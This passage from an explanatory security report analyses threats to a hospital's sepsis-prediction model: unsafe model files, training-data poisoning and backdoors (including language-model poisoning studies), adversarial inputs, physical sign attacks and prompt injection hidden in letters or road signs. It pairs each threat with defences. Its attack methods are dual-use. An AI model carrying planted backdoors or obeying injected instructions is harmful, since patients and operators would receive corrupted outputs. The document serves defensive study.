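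Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files to see how programmers load the models. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's origin or hash. They judged that the code in 553 places loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its vulnerability. That figure is probably too high because it includes code that does not mention a protective setting, and current versions of PyTorch and Keras use restricted loading and safe mode by default. The 48 places where programmers explicitly allowed the model developer's code to run are stronger evidence of risky practice.

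### Safe formats, signatures and isolation

**Adoption of safe formats.** Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face. In April 2026 it also moved to the PyTorch Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). However, Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of the collections with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files. Those with only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month in total. Many collections keep a pickle copy next to the safetensors file for older programs, so the hospital should set its loading program to accept only safetensors.

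A signing program calculates a hash for every file of a model, writes the hashes into a list and signs the list, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. If someone later changes even one weight, the signature check fails. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Checking a signature would reveal that an intruder had replaced files on a hub after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but not that a model already contained malicious code when the developer signed it.

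Signing is also useful within the hospital. If the engineers sign the sepsis model after training and the serving program checks the signature, an intruder on the cluster can no longer swap the file unnoticed. For this to work, the engineers must keep the signing key off the cluster.

**Isolated loading.** Engineers can open a downloaded model on a machine without network access, patient data or passwords, save its weights in the safetensors format and copy only that file to the cluster. Any malicious code in the original can then run only on the isolated machine, which the engineers can erase. If the model's structure is defined by its developer's own code instead of a standard library, someone has to read that code before it runs on the cluster.

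A model with a suspicious computation graph would have to stay isolated in daily use as well. The program that processes nurses' notes only needs to receive text and return numbers, so a firewall can block every other connection. The model could then not send a stolen login key over those blocked connections, but it could still return wrong numbers.

### Who is responsible

Library developers place much of the responsibility on users. When Digregorio and colleagues reported the HDF5 flaw in 2025, Google's security team declined to treat it as a security problem and said it did not consider safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary. It added that loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code, because "models are code". The team said it was not speaking for Keras's developers, who fixed the flaw. TensorFlow's developers also warn that SavedModel files from untrusted sources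 are insecure. Hugging Face advises users to choose trusted sources, read the code and specify an exact version, but enforces none of this.

The researchers agree that users should treat models as code. They object to names such as "safe mode", which suggest that someone else has already dealt with the problem, and want developers to require users to enable insecure old formats explicitly. Nguyen and colleagues note that libraries, hubs and users each leave part of the checking to the others. Many libraries download models through the same few Hugging Face functions, so Nguyen and colleagues propose that these functions warn users or ask for their approval when they request a flagged model.

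Warning users at download seems better than leaving each of them to inspect the files. To confirm that one flagged Flair model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to review its operations by hand and then read the library's source code. Few hospitals have anyone who could do this, and a warning would reach thousands of projects at once. But it would depend on the same scanners that labelled two working attacks "Safe", so hospitals would still need to isolate any model that comes from a source they do not know.

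## Poisoned training data

Safe file formats and signatures do not protect the hospital network against false records in its training table. The training program computes the weights from all the records, including the false ones, and the model then gives wrong results for some patients.

### One search inside another

An attacker who can add examples conducts a second search around the training program's own search for the parameters with the smallest average error. If $D_c$ is the clean table and $D_p$ the set of added records, the attacker looks for

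$$\min_{D_p}\ A\big(\hat\theta(D_p)\big), \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(D_p)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|D_c\cup D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c\cup D_p} L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big).$$

The inner search is ordinary training, which the hospital itself runs on the clean and added records together. The attacker's measure of error, $A$, is small when the trained model does what the attacker wants. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for attacks on single cases and notes that the problem is hard to solve directly because the added records affect $A$ only through training. Testing each candidate record would require retraining the model, so attackers use approximations. In gradient matching, for example, they adjust the added records until a training step on them moves the parameters in almost the same direction as a step on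 the wrong answer would.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, distinguish three kinds of poisoning, which correspond to different choices of $A$:

| Attack | $A$ is small when | In the hospital network | Does a normal accuracy test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | The model is wrong about many patients | Alarms become useless on every ward | Usually |
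| Chosen case | The model is wrong about one particular patient | No alarm for one person whose readings the attacker can predict | Hardly ever |
| Backdoor | The model is wrong whenever a trigger is present and right otherwise | A temperature entered as 37.003 degrees silences the alarm | No, unless the test data contain the trigger |

A rough calculation shows why the last two can succeed with few records. Suppose that 200 earlier patients had readings very similar to the chosen patient's, and that 160 of them developed sepsis. A flexible model will give this patient a score near 160/200 = 0.8. If the attacker adds $m$ records with the same readings and the label 0, the score falls to about $160/(200+m)$, which is below the alarm threshold of 0.7 once $m$ reaches 29. In a table of one million rows, 29 records are about 0.003%.

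More honest data makes this attack harder only if it includes more patients of this type. With 2,000 similar patients, the attacker would need 286 false records. A backdoor triggered by a temperature of 37.003 degrees does not have to outweigh any honest records, because none contain that temperature. An attacker who wants to cause general damage has to outweigh honest records throughout the table, so the effort grows with the table's size. The exact numbers would differ for real models, which also generalise between dissimilar patients.

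### Poison with correct labels

An attacker who cannot influence the doctor's diagnosis can still plant a backdoor by putting the trigger into the records of patients who did not have sepsis. The label 0 is then correct, and the model may learn to treat the trigger as a sign of health. The effect is weak if the model can already predict the label from the other readings, so the attacker also shifts those readings towards the borderline to make the trigger the best remaining clue.

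Cinà and colleagues describe feature collision, another method for making a network misclassify a chosen input. A neural network first converts an input into a list of numbers, its features, and then uses these to classify it. The attacker slightly changes a correctly labelled example from another class until its features nearly match those of the target input. After training, the target lies among examples of the wrong class. This works only if the part of the network that calculates the features stays fixed, because training it further would separate the example and the target again.

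The hospital's downloaded model for nurses' notes is one such fixed part. An attacker with the same public model could word the notes on several healthy patients so that the model computes features for them similar to those of a future patient's notes. The healthy patients' diagnoses would still be correct, so a doctor who checked every diagnosis in the table would find no mistake.

### The 250-document experiment

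In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered, while their percentage of the training data hardly did. The group came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. For years, researchers had described poisoning by the percentage of training data that an attacker controls. This implied that large language models are hard to poison, because even a small percentage of their training text is an enormous amount.

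The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the two smallest also on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random places and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

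The researchers tried to make the model write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. They then compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity is high when a text is hard to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

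The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest training set was

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}=\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00016\%.$$

For the smallest model, trained on its standard 12 billion tokens, the poisoned share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as high. An attacker would have to place about 155,000 such documents to poison 0.1% of the largest training set, the share assumed in earlier work.

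Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviour. The researchers continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a small, specialised data set) to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to this attack's success.

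The experiment did not cover a complete attack on a product. Before release, developers train a language model further to be helpful and refuse harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted earlier survives this training. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful steps in certain situations, needs more poisoned examples. Random gibberish is probably also easier to filter out of training data than a plausible false sentence. The number of poisoned examples needed stayed constant while the clean data grew twentyfold, but it may not stay constant for models many times larger than 13 billion parameters.

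### How false data get into a training set

Most studies of poisoning assume that the attacker can change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) examines how an outsider could do this. Many large image collections are only lists of web links and captions, because copies of the images would take too much storage or infringe copyright. When the owner of a linked web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy the domain and put a different image at the old address. Everyone who downloads the collection after that gets the new image instead of the one the collection's makers saw.

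At 2023 prices, control over 0.01% of the LAION-400M collection, or about 40,000 images, cost no more than 60 dollars a year. The researchers bought a few expired domains for each of ten collections and logged the requests without delivering any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on that copy. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of cases.

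Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Editors remove most vandalism within minutes, but developers of language models download periodic snapshots of the encyclopaedia. The snapshot program copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a given article and insert false text just before. The false text stayed in the snapshot even if an editor removed it from the website minutes later. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could have manipulated up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens in this way.

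The hospital's own table doesn't come from the web, but its downloaded notes model may well have been trained on web text. People with ordinary hospital jobs can alter the table. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and people who document treatment. None of them would need access to the training program to poison the data. A technician could enter false lactate values during normal work, or set a monitor to record blood pressure slightly too high.

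Abtahi and colleagues also describe a scenario in which a group sends healthy people to doctors to report scripted symptoms. Software that writes up the consultations would add the invented histories to the patient records, and other models would later learn from those records. The researchers estimate the cost at 50,000 to 200,000 dollars, but they know of no precedent for the scenario and have low confidence in it.

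Poisoned data can also come from user feedback. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversations and soon repeated the offensive statements that users fed it. The sepsis system would have the same weakness if nurses could mark alarms as false and the engineers used these marks as labels. Someone with a nurse's login could then train the model not to raise alarms for a certain type of patient. Overworked nurses who dismissed most alarms unread would unintentionally have a similar effect.

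### Medical studies

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues tested the effect of medical misinformation in The Pile, a widely used public collection of training text. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false statements about vaccines. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they report that this took 2,000 articles, written by a language model for five dollars, and that harmful content rose by 4.8%. The poisoned model's results in standard language tests did not change, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

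This attack used no trigger, so any user who asked about vaccines might have received a false answer. The 4.8% figure is the increase in harmful answers over a model trained without the added articles, not the share of answers that were harmful. The models were small, with 1.3 or 4 billion parameters. The result is consistent with the 250-document experiment but does not confirm its main finding, because the test used only one share of vaccine articles and cannot show whether a larger training set would need more of them.

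The study's supplement groups The Pile's sources by how easily strangers could plant text in them. Most medical terms came from PubMed research papers, which experts had reviewed, but a significant number came from a general web crawl that nobody had reviewed. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by using only reviewed sources for medical knowledge, but would lose much of the everyday language in which patients describe their symptoms.

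Abtahi and colleagues make the strongest claims in the medical work published in 2026. From 41 earlier studies, they conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise medical AI systems regardless of the size of the data set, and that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months. They ran no new experiment, and the detection times are estimates. In their opening example, an insider places 250 manipulated images among one million so that a model overlooks lung cancer in certain groups of patients. Souly and colleagues trained only language models, and their trigger was text that did not otherwise occur in the training data. Clean medical data would include images of patients from the targeted groups, and these would contradict the poisoned images. It is therefore only a hypothesis that 250 images would be enough to poison such a model.

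*Secure yet fragile* reports tests on medical images with federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. Each hospital trains on its own data and sends only the changes in parameters to a central server. A dishonest participant can send manipulated changes, and the others cannot inspect the data behind them. With the most common method of combining the changes, a backdoor worked on up to 100% of images containing the trigger. Another method cut this to 0% on one data set but remained highly vulnerable on another.

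*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the case closest to the hospital's notes model, a successful backdoor attack on clinical language models that use doctors' and nurses' notes to predict whether a patient will die in hospital.

### Doubts about success rates and access

Researchers usually test poisoning attacks on specific inputs by picking targets at random and reporting the average success rate. Xu and colleagues argue that this average is misleading because it mixes easy targets with hard ones. They took 100 photographs of planes from a standard set of small images, tried to make the model misclassify each one as each of nine wrong classes, and trained the model eight times for each of the 900 combinations. The attacker could alter 1% of the training images, but could not change them visibly or label them falsely. On average, 79% of the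 attempts succeeded. The attack worked every time in 59% of the combinations, while in 17% it worked in fewer than 40% of the attempts.

To predict how hard an image would be to poison, the researchers trained clean models from 100 different starting points and recorded how often each model classified the image correctly during training. Images that the models classified correctly early and consistently were harder to poison. For some wrong classes, the attack's success rate was 47% for these images, compared with 94% for images that the models classified less consistently.

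The average therefore overstates the danger for clear cases and understates it for borderline ones. In a hospital, an attacker would struggle to hide a patient with textbook sepsis from the alarm, but a doctor would probably recognise that patient anyway. The alarm matters most for patients with ambiguous readings, who are also the easiest to target. The engineers could use the same measurement to find these patients in advance and ask for a second opinion on them.

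The attacker in these tests also had considerable advantages. Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the clean training data, the model's design and the training method, and they note that attacks are much less successful when the attacker must use a substitute model. In the hospital's table of one million rows, 1% would be 10,000 rows, far more than one technician could falsify without anyone noticing.

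There is little evidence of real attacks. Carlini and colleagues searched two of the image collections for domains that had changed owners and now delivered different images, and found no sign of poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues state that their scenarios are not documented incidents. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says that for medical tools that look up documents or act as agents, manipulated inputs at the time of use are often a more pressing problem than poisoned training data. However, the lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a model with a well-made backdoor looks normal in standard tests.

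### Provenance, hashes and access rules

The attack through expired domains fails if the makers of a collection publish a hash for every image, because a replaced image no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues warned the makers of ten collections, and six adopted the recommended checks. Hashes also reject images with harmless changes, such as a new size. The researchers found that about 175 million of the 408 million images in LAION-400M had changed noticeably by April 2022, a few months after its release. A strict check would therefore have discarded at least 43% of the collection, although they had found no trace of the attack. For Wikipedia, they proposed taking articles in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to check them.

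In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published guidance on AI data security with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends recording the provenance of data, checking hashes and digitally signing authorised changes. In the hospital, each laboratory could sign its results when it produces them, and the training program could reject any row whose signature doesn't match. An intruder on the cluster could then not lower a stored lactate value unnoticed, if the engineers had kept the provenance record through all conversions and averages.

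A valid signature does not show that the value is true. The laboratory would correctly sign the result of a blood sample that someone had swapped at the bedside, and the scripted patients would also leave genuine records.

Access rules and logs fill part of this gap. Cinà and colleagues recommend that only authorised people can change training data and that a log records who changed what. If engineers later find suspicious records, the log may show that most came from one account. Abtahi and colleagues warn that privacy law can make it harder to search for suspicious records, since a pattern may be visible only when someone compares many patients' records or combines those of several hospitals.

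### Filtering

Filters look for poisoned examples before or after a first round of training. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines two known methods for medical images. Both examine activations, the intermediate numbers a trained model calculates for each example. The spectral method looks for a direction in which a few examples differ strongly from others with the same label. The clustering method divides the examples with one label into groups and flags an unusually small, separate group.

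Such methods depend on poisoned examples looking different inside the model, as examples with a shared trigger often do. They work less well on a few dozen altered records without a trigger. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of the hospital's million rows, staff would have to search about 10,000 flagged rows for 29 false ones. Deleting all the flagged rows instead would probably remove many patients with rare diseases, whose readings are unusual for medical reasons, and make the model less reliable for these patients.

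*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls it impractical and prohibitively expensive for experts to screen all of a language model's training text. Alber and colleagues therefore checked the finished model's answers against a database of 416,302 accepted relationships between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the check found 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. At those rates, for every 1,000 harmful answers, it would miss 81 and flag about 211 harmless ones. It would also tend to flag a correct statement about a new treatment until someone added that treatment to the database.

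### A vote with a guarantee

One defence puts a mathematical bound on the effect of poisoned data. The engineers divide the patients among, say, 101 tables by a fixed rule based on the patient number, and train one model on each table. For a new patient, each model votes for or against an alarm, and the majority decides.

A fake patient's records end up in only one table, so they can change at most one vote, however cleverly the attacker designs them. Each changed vote takes one from the leading answer and gives one to the other, which reduces the lead by two. If $a$ models vote for the leading answer and $b$ for the other, the decision is safe from $m$ poisoned patients as long as

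$$m < \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

With 80 votes for an alarm and 21 against, the bound is 29.5. After 29 successful manipulations, the alarm would still win by 51 votes to 50, but a thirtieth could suppress it. The engineers can calculate this margin for each new patient without knowing what the attacker did.

Each model, however, learns from less than 1% of the patients. If a rare form of sepsis occurred in 50 patients, at most 50 of the 101 models would be trained on a case, and the rest could outvote them. The defence suppresses the influence of small groups of records, whether they are false or merely unusual. To guarantee a prediction against poisoned records from 250 patients, at least 501 models would be needed, and all would have to agree. Splitting the largest training set in the experiment by Souly and colleagues among 501 language models would leave each with only about 520 million tokens,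 too few to train a useful model as large as the original.

The bound also assumes that the models share no manipulated component. If all 101 use the same downloaded model to process notes and it contains a backdoor, one phrase in a nurse's note could change every vote.

### Further training on clean data

A model may lose a backdoor if it is trained further on clean examples. In the language-switching test, Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples through the earlier training, even though the attack had worked almost perfectly in every case before the clean training began. They compared only three ways of spreading the examples and drew no general rule from them. Earlier studies of whether backdoors survive later training are also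 inconclusive.

The hospital can use this effect only if it has data that it knows to be clean. Monthly retraining on the full table does not help, because the table still contains the false records. The engineers could finish each training run with several thousand cases that two doctors have checked independently, which might weaken an unknown backdoor. They could not easily tell whether this had worked, because they would have no trigger to test the model with. Removing a backdoor is easier once someone has discovered it.

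### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that certain backdoors are beyond any practical test. In their setting, a customer pays an outside company to train a model, and the company itself is the attacker. It delivers a model $\tilde h$ and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any input and change it slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $T$, which outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, reacts almost identically to $\tilde h$ and to an honestly trained model $h$:

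$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\big|\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is negligible, meaning it shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The first construction works for any model, but it hides the backdoor only from customers who can do no more than send inputs and see outputs. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, spread over small details of the input such as the last digits of the readings. If the signature is valid, the model gives the company's chosen answer. The customer would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the manipulated and original models differ. Examples of inputs that activate the backdoor do not help to create new ones.

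The second construction hides the backdoor even from customers who can examine the model's parameters and the training data. It applies to a learning method called random Fourier features, which draws random numbers and then fits a simple model using them. The company uses the customer's data and otherwise follows the method exactly, but it chooses numbers that contain the backdoor and look random to anyone without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a simple neural network with one hidden layer.

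These proofs assume that certain computing problems are hard. The signature construction assumes a secure signature scheme. The construction for random Fourier features assumes the hardness of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some modern encryption also relies on lattice problems. The construction for the simple neural network assumes that nobody can efficiently find a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random network. Most experts believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The stronger result also covers only particular learning methods, and does not show that someone could hide a backdoor equally well in a large modern language model.

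The theorem does not show that poisoned records are undetectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that attacks through the data would probably not meet their definition, because spectral methods can often find such poison. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes a related argument about backdoors that enter training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a training program can learn the trigger rule from such examples, a defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same program and reconstruct the rule about equally well. An attacker cannot plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn.

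Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the text, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. When it depended on a cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. The argument applies only if the defender already has inputs that trigger the backdoor, as might be the case after an incident. The result could therefore help a hospital understand a backdoor it already knows about, but not find one it doesn't suspect.

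The hospital's choice of trainer therefore matters at least as much as its choice of data. If the hospital only rents computing power from a company, it can supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the company trained the model correctly, though such proofs take far more computation than the training. This doesn't help if the company also chooses the training method, because the hospital then has nothing to compare the training with. Training the delivered model further isn't a safe remedy either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors with signatures can survive it.

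They also analyse a defence that leaves the backdoor in place and disturbs its trigger. The serving program adds random noise to each patient's readings and averages the scores over many noisy copies. This can destroy a signature hidden in the last digits, but the engineers have to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A trainer who knows how much noise the hospital uses can design a backdoor that needs larger changes. Too much noise also makes the scores useless for every patient.

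## Attacks through the inputs of a deployed model

An attacker can make a model give a patient a wrong score by making tiny changes to the readings, even if the model has no backdoor and learned only from untampered records. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and a very simple model is enough to show how they work.

### Why small changes add up

Suppose that a simple sepsis model takes 1,000 readings $x$, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to get a total, $w\cdot x$. An attacker can change each reading by at most $\varepsilon$. To push the total up as far as possible, the attacker raises every reading that has a positive weight and lowers every reading that has a negative one. If $\delta$ stands for these changes, they all add up in the same direction:

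$$w\cdot(x+\delta)-w\cdot x=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{1000}|w_i|.$$

If the absolute weights average 0.1, their sum is 100, and $\varepsilon = 0.02$ shifts the total $z$ by 2. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns $z$ into a probability, which is 27% for $z = -1$ and 73% for $z = +1$. If an alarm sounds at 70%, the attacker can set it off for a patient at low risk by raising the probability from 27% to 73%, or silence it by making the opposite changes, which lower the probability from 73% to 27%.

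Engineers usually scale readings so that the typical difference between patients is about 1. If blood pressure typically varies by 20 points between patients, a change of 0.02 in the scaled reading is a change of 0.4 points, which is too small for a nurse to notice.

Ordinary measurement errors of the same size do almost no harm because they mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same absolute value, random changes of ±0.02 typically shift the total by about $0.02\times 0.1\times\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.06$, which moves 73% to 72%. The attacker's shift is about 32 times as large. So a model can pass every test with noisy data and still be easy to deceive.

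How far the attacker can shift the total also depends on the number of readings. With ten readings and the same weights, the shift could be only 0.02. The attacker can make small changes in far more places in a waveform with 250 readings a second or a photograph with a million pixels, although the effect is weaker if training makes the weights smaller as the number of inputs grows.

### The gradient-sign step

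A neural network does not have one fixed weight for each reading. However, an attacker who knows its parameters can calculate the gradient, which shows how much the error would rise or fall if each reading changed slightly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used only its signs:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

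Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the error $L$, whereas the attacker leaves $\theta$ unchanged and alters the input $x$ to increase $L$. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. High confidence therefore does not indicate that an input is genuine.

Attackers usually get better results by repeating the step with a smaller size $\alpha$:

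$$x^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big).$$

If a reading is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the clip function moves it back to that limit. Recalculating the gradient helps because the effect of one reading can depend on the others. For example, a fast pulse may have little effect on the model's output at normal blood pressure but a large effect once the attacker has slightly lowered the blood pressure reading. This repeated form is called projected gradient descent.

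Goodfellow and colleagues believed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like the linear model above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks that consist of many linear pieces. If the explanation were right, an input and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece, but they lay on different ones, and a path in the attack's direction crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The linear argument is therefore at best part of the explanation for neural networks, although the attack method still works and the arithmetic is correct for linear models.

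An attacker may not have to calculate new changes for each patient. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, a paper on models that classify heart waveforms, mentions universal perturbations, which cause a network to misclassify almost any input they are added to. Someone who had tampered with a monitor's software could add one such pattern to every waveform it sends.

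### Attacks by query and by transfer

A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering one reading at a time and comparing the scores. For 1,000 readings, one estimate takes 2,000 queries. At the bedside, where the model returns a score every five minutes, this would take about a week. A clinic that can use its account to send the scoring service ten queries a second would need less than four minutes.

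Random search does not use the model's gradient. The attacker changes a few readings, sends the altered input to the model, and keeps the change if the score moves in the desired direction or undoes it otherwise. Square Attack, a widely used method, does this to images by changing square patches. Such attacks need many queries, so limiting queries per account makes them slower and easier to notice.

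In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the input on a different model and hopes that it also deceives the target. This often works because models trained for the same task learn to rely on similar features, but the success rate varies widely, so a high rate against a known model is a poor guide to the danger to an unknown one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 simulated scenes to compare patterns that make a model detect a stop sign where there is none. One older pattern deceived the model it was designed for in 98.6% of cases, but seven other models in at most 20.4%. The paper's own attack, DiffSign, had success rates between 42% and 100% against seven models that were not used to prepare it.

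### Signs and sensors

A pattern on a poster has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Attackers therefore simulate many such conditions $t$ and look for a pattern $\delta$ that works well on average:

$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_t\Big[L\big(f_\theta(t(\delta)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\Big].$$

Here the error is small when the model detects the sign the attacker wants. DiffSign combines this search with a text-to-image generator so that the poster resembles an advertisement or street art. When Ma and colleagues removed the part of the search that rewards deceiving the model, the success rate in simulation fell below 1%, so an odd-looking picture alone is not enough.

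They printed the patterns as posters 60 centimetres wide and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The average success rate was 83.3%, measured as the share of video frames in which the model saw the false sign:

| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h speed limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The researchers then tested cars from two major brands without knowing how the cars' sign recognition worked. They drove each car past a poster ten times per scenario and watched the displays inside. Because commercial systems can store the locations of signs, the researchers drove away between passes and checked that the sign was no longer in the car's memory. In 97% of the passes, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign.

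This test shows that the cars displayed a false sign, but not that they would have braked. Ma and colleagues tested the car's reaction only in a simulator, where DiffSign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs and the older attacks caused none. The simulated car recognised at least one of the older patterns only at short range, too late to affect its driving. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a similar finding by other researchers that attacks that made one component miss more than 70% of objects sometimes had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracks objects over time and plans the route.

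People would probably notice some of the posters. In a survey of 121 people, only 41% thought DiffSign's pictures were likely to appear in daily life. However, just 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

Attackers can also deceive the sensors themselves. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), a coordinated attack on camera and LiDAR made a perception model detect objects that did not exist in 342 of 400 attempts (85.5%). *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, describes how an attack that hides a real object could cause a collision. The LiDAR has to miss the object continuously and at close range, and the car has to give its LiDAR more weight than its other sensors.

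Consumer drones that follow a person have a similar weakness. In *FlyTrap* (2025), researchers used a patterned umbrella to draw such drones close enough that someone could catch them. They tested three commercial models, flying each ten times, and the umbrella could deceive all three.

In hospitals, an attacker could interfere with a measurement before any computer records it. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) describes a 2013 demonstration in which Foo Kune and colleagues used radio waves to change the sensor readings of implanted defibrillators, devices that correct dangerous heart rhythms with electric shocks. The wiring acts as an antenna, and the electronics extract the slower false signal from the radio wave that carries it.

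Most other attacks on medical sensors use the network. *DSTAN-Med* (2026) describes attackers who intercept unencrypted readings, take over the device that forwards them, or imitate a wireless sensor. They can keep the readings below the alarm threshold during a real emergency, or trigger so many false alarms that staff stop trusting the monitor. *SAMD* (2026) reports that an automated tool, applied to the documents of five medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), produced attack scenarios with an accuracy of 95.3%. Nobody attacked the devices, so this figure measures how well the scenarios fit them, not how often the attacks would succeed.

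### Instructions hidden in text

A general language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it processes as one sequence of words. Nothing reliably marks where the instructions end, so the model may follow instructions that an attacker has put in a document. This attack is called prompt injection. The hospital's notes model only turns text into numbers and follows no instructions. But if the engineers replaced it with a general language model that summarises patients' letters, an attacker could hide an instruction in a referral letter, in white type on a white background, to report no signs of infection.

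Attackers can also put the text on a real object. The Decoder reported on experiments by Burbano and colleagues on models that process images and language. A drone looking for a police car followed a civilian car with a sign reading "POLICE SANTA CRUZ", and attacks on this tracking system succeeded in 95.5% of cases. In another test, the sign "Turn left" made a simulated car turn even though people were crossing the road. heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs*, which appears to describe the same study, gives a success rate of 87% for signs shown to remote-controlled model cars. Systems that used OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the instructions on the signs in more than 70% of cases, and those that used the open model InternVL did so in about half.

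These attackers needed no gradients and no knowledge of the model. The hospital can limit the damage by restricting what the language model may do. If the model's summary cannot cancel an alarm or change a record, a hidden instruction cannot directly switch off a safeguard, though it can still mislead a doctor.

### Adversarial training and its price

In adversarial training, engineers attack their own model while they train it:

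$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{|\delta_{ij}|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for all } j} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner search looks for the worst permitted change to each training example, and the outer search adjusts the model's parameters so that it classifies even the changed example correctly. With ten gradient steps in the inner search, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

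*RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended image models, measures how many images a model classifies correctly with and without an attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added a comparison with ordinary models. This table shows the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of very small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

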